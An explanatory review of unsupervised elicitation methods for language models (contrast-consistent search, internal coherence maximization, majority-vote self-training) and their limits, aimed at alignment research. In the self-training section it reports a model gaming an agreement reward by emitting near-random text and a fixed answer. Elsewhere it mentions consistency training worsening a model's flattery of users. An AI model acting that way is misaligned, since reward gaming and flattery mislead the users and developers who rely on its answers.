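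Alice's view could affect the probes even when it didn't appear next to the question. In another experiment, the prompt showed her sorting texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics.

The consistency rule may also have contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, does not use the rule but made similar predictions. Scott Emmons calculated from Burns and colleagues' data that it was 97% to 98% as effective as the original method.

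Adding more consistency rules might help, since a feature like "Banana" would fail a test involving "and" or "or". But Alice's beliefs could still pass, because a person's beliefs are largely consistent. Burns has argued that a model will contain only a few features that resemble truth this closely, so people could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

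### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for coherent labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with unlabeled claims, such as proposed solutions to math problems, and tries to label each one true or false. It gives a set of labels $D$ the score

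$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled claims}) - I(D)$$

$P$ is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to label $y_i$ for claim $x_i$ after seeing the other claims with their labels. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labeled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$.

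Suppose a model must label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with their reverses. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, logic allows four sets of labels. The pretrained model can predict the labels best when they follow one idea of harmlessness, and the idea it already has favors honesty and correct code. The pretrained model therefore determines which of the four sets is chosen.

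Trying every set of labels for 2,560 claims would be impossible, so ICM improves one set step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model considers most likely given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. Early in the search, also accept some changes that lower it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

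The researchers then trained the model on the labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of models trained on reference labels. The reference labels were correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each came from one human annotator.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
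| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not reported |

People were only about 60% accurate on the blog posts, so the method brought out an ability the model could not have learned from their labels. The contradiction rule mattered much more on Alpaca than on TruthfulQA. Without it, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every claim the same label, which is highly predictable but useless. This seldom happened on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell only moderately.

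Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scored replies during the training of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic model rated this assistant about as good on average as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. When the researchers tested the reward models themselves, the one trained on 5,000 human preferences was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two hard sets of questions, the model trained on human preferences reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others were close to guessing.

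ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the unlabeled poems or in the model's concept of a good poem indicated that preference. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can elicit only concepts that are already salient to the model.

Theoretical work has reached a compatible conclusion. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a model:

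$$\log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

Some methods learn from a few labeled examples while favoring answers that are probable under some prior. Their guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers, and a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. When there are no labels, this argument relies on a conjecture.

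Qiu and colleagues compare the process to reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises principles and particular judgments until they fit together. On their account, though, the pretrained model already contained the information about which answers are correct. The search therefore depends on the quality of that model, and if most of its training data repeats the same mistake, the mistaken answers may be the most coherent ones.

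### Tests on less convenient data

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. A researcher with correct labels could have stopped at the peak, but ICM is meant for questions without an answer key, so its users can't measure accuracy and need the method to work the first time.

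They also question the TruthfulQA result. They say the experiment's contradiction rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when both were true or both were false, so it contained information from the answer key. If a model recognized one answer as obviously false, the rule could reveal that others were false too.

Much simpler methods did nearly as well on some tasks. On GSM8K and Alpaca, training on the model's first guesses, with contradictions removed, was almost enough. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that these datasets are too easy to show whether a method would work when a salient human belief is wrong.

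In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the same group built harder datasets and tested contrast-consistent search and several other methods on them. These included a less compute-intensive relative of ICM that repeatedly uses a model's own labels as examples in the next prompt. They did not run ICM itself.

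In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which suggests that distractions lower accuracy more when they are more salient to the model.

Politicians' statements gave a more natural test because each had a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better. The exceptions combined many directions in the activations. Judging only by how well the answers fit together, we could easily mistake a consistent sorting by politics for a sorting by truth.

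The methods also gave confident answers to questions that have no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC above 0.8, but all of them answered about as confidently on the political claims as on the math.

Attempts to fix contrast-consistent search have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to make it less sensitive to distracting features by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tested this method and combinations of methods. Some combinations did better, but none was reliable.

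### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can reward a model directly for being consistent instead of searching for coherent labels. Oesterheld's comparison of prompts only approximated such a reward. In the most studied version, developers have the model answer a problem many times and reward each answer that matches the most common one.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this on math problems with a Qwen model. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about double its level before training. On two of three training sets, this accuracy matched that from training with correct answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement rose sharply. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem, which earns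 the maximum reward because the answers always agree.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the rise and the fall. If the most common answer has probability $p$, a full update on the agreement reward changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,w}{p\,w + (1 - p)}$$

where $w$ is greater than 1 and depends on how far the training allows the model to move. Each update multiplies the odds of the favorite by $w$. With $w = 2$, an answer that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.75, 0.86 and 0.92. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 as long as the favorite stays the same and each step raises its probability. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula, so a wrong favorite grows just as fast as a right one.

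They also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. This can raise accuracy, because a model that prefers the right answer but often gives a wrong one will do so less often. Across five such rewards, however, accuracy eventually fell under nearly all the settings they tried, though small training sets were safer.

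Other experiments also show that answers can agree without being accurate. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster under majority voting than under training with correct answers, but accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its limit. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority is wrong much more often on harder problems, where people most need a substitute for an answer key.

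More samples won't solve this, since they only measure a stable wrong preference more precisely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that we generally can't tell when the most common answer is wrong without outside supervision, because a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

Consistency training can also improve models that judge other models' answers. *ConsistRM* (2026) trained such judges by rewarding consistency, without human feedback. Scores on standard benchmarks rose by 1.3 points for one model and 1.6 for another. A variant of the reward made results worse, apparently because the model learned to produce confident but wrong tokens.

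Agreement also doesn't determine which of two conflicting outputs should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its stated rules match its behavior. If the model says it refuses a certain kind of request but then complies, training can make it refuse or make it state a looser rule. Similarly, training a model to give coherent complexity and uncertainty ratings could change either rating, and the model could simply learn to copy one into the other.

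Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for self-consistency anyway, because looking at one answer at a time doesn't reveal some faults. For example, a model that adapts its answers to the user's opinion may seem reasonable in each conversation. The researchers would combine the consistency reward with ordinary training on correct answers, to prevent trivial solutions such as rating every question 7. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made a model's flattery of users worse.

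### Coherence as evidence after selection

Coherence is weaker evidence once we select for it, because selection lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a set of labels has a 0.9 chance of passing a coherence check if it tracks truth and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. If we choose one set in advance and it passes, the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

Now suppose that a search tests 20 sets, far fewer than real searches cover, and returns one that passes. If the sets pass or fail independently, at least one will pass 98.8% of the time when none tracks truth, and 99.9% of the time when one does. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a successful search is almost no evidence that any of the sets tracks truth.

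If we already know that exactly one of the 20 sets tracks truth, the check helps us find it. A set picked at random from those that pass has a 22% chance of being the right one, compared with 5% before the check. ICM works in roughly this situation, because the pretrained model has already narrowed the candidates to concepts that people use.

A check that the search did not use keeps its full value as evidence. Suppose the chosen set also passes an independent check, with the same 0.9 chance of passing if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The probability that it is the right set then rises from 22% to 56%. With a trained model, researchers can get such a check by leaving some consistency rules out of training and testing them afterward. These rules have to differ enough from the ones used in training, since a model that has learned to make "yes" and "no" add up to 1 will probably do the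 same for "true" and "false".

Even a new rule is useless if the wrong answers would also satisfy it, as Alice's opinions might. A better check would be to change her stated opinion, which should be irrelevant, but not the movie review, and see whether the answers change. But researchers can run this check only if they suspect that Alice is the problem. Canavan and colleagues warn that on tasks people can't grade, a method may fail without anyone noticing.

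We can use an outside measure without guessing what went wrong, and a small one can be enough. With 100 correctly labeled questions, we could easily tell a probe that is 75% accurate from one that performs at chance. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small labeled set to stop training before the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a limited number of correct labels prevented the collapse when the researchers used them on the errors that distorted training most, but not when they chose the labels in other ways. The labels used on those errors still produced strong gains when the researchers discarded all the model-generated labels.

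A program can also do the checking. Running code shows whether it passes its tests, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how confident the model is. He et al. found that rewards based on this kind of verification kept improving a model without the usual collapse.

When neither people nor programs can check the answers to a set of questions, correct labels have to come from easier questions. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple number comparisons and used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. With a large Llama model, the probe's AUC was 0.87, higher than that of any method trained on unlabeled commands that were nearly all safe. With a smaller Llama model, the probe's AUC was only 0.67.
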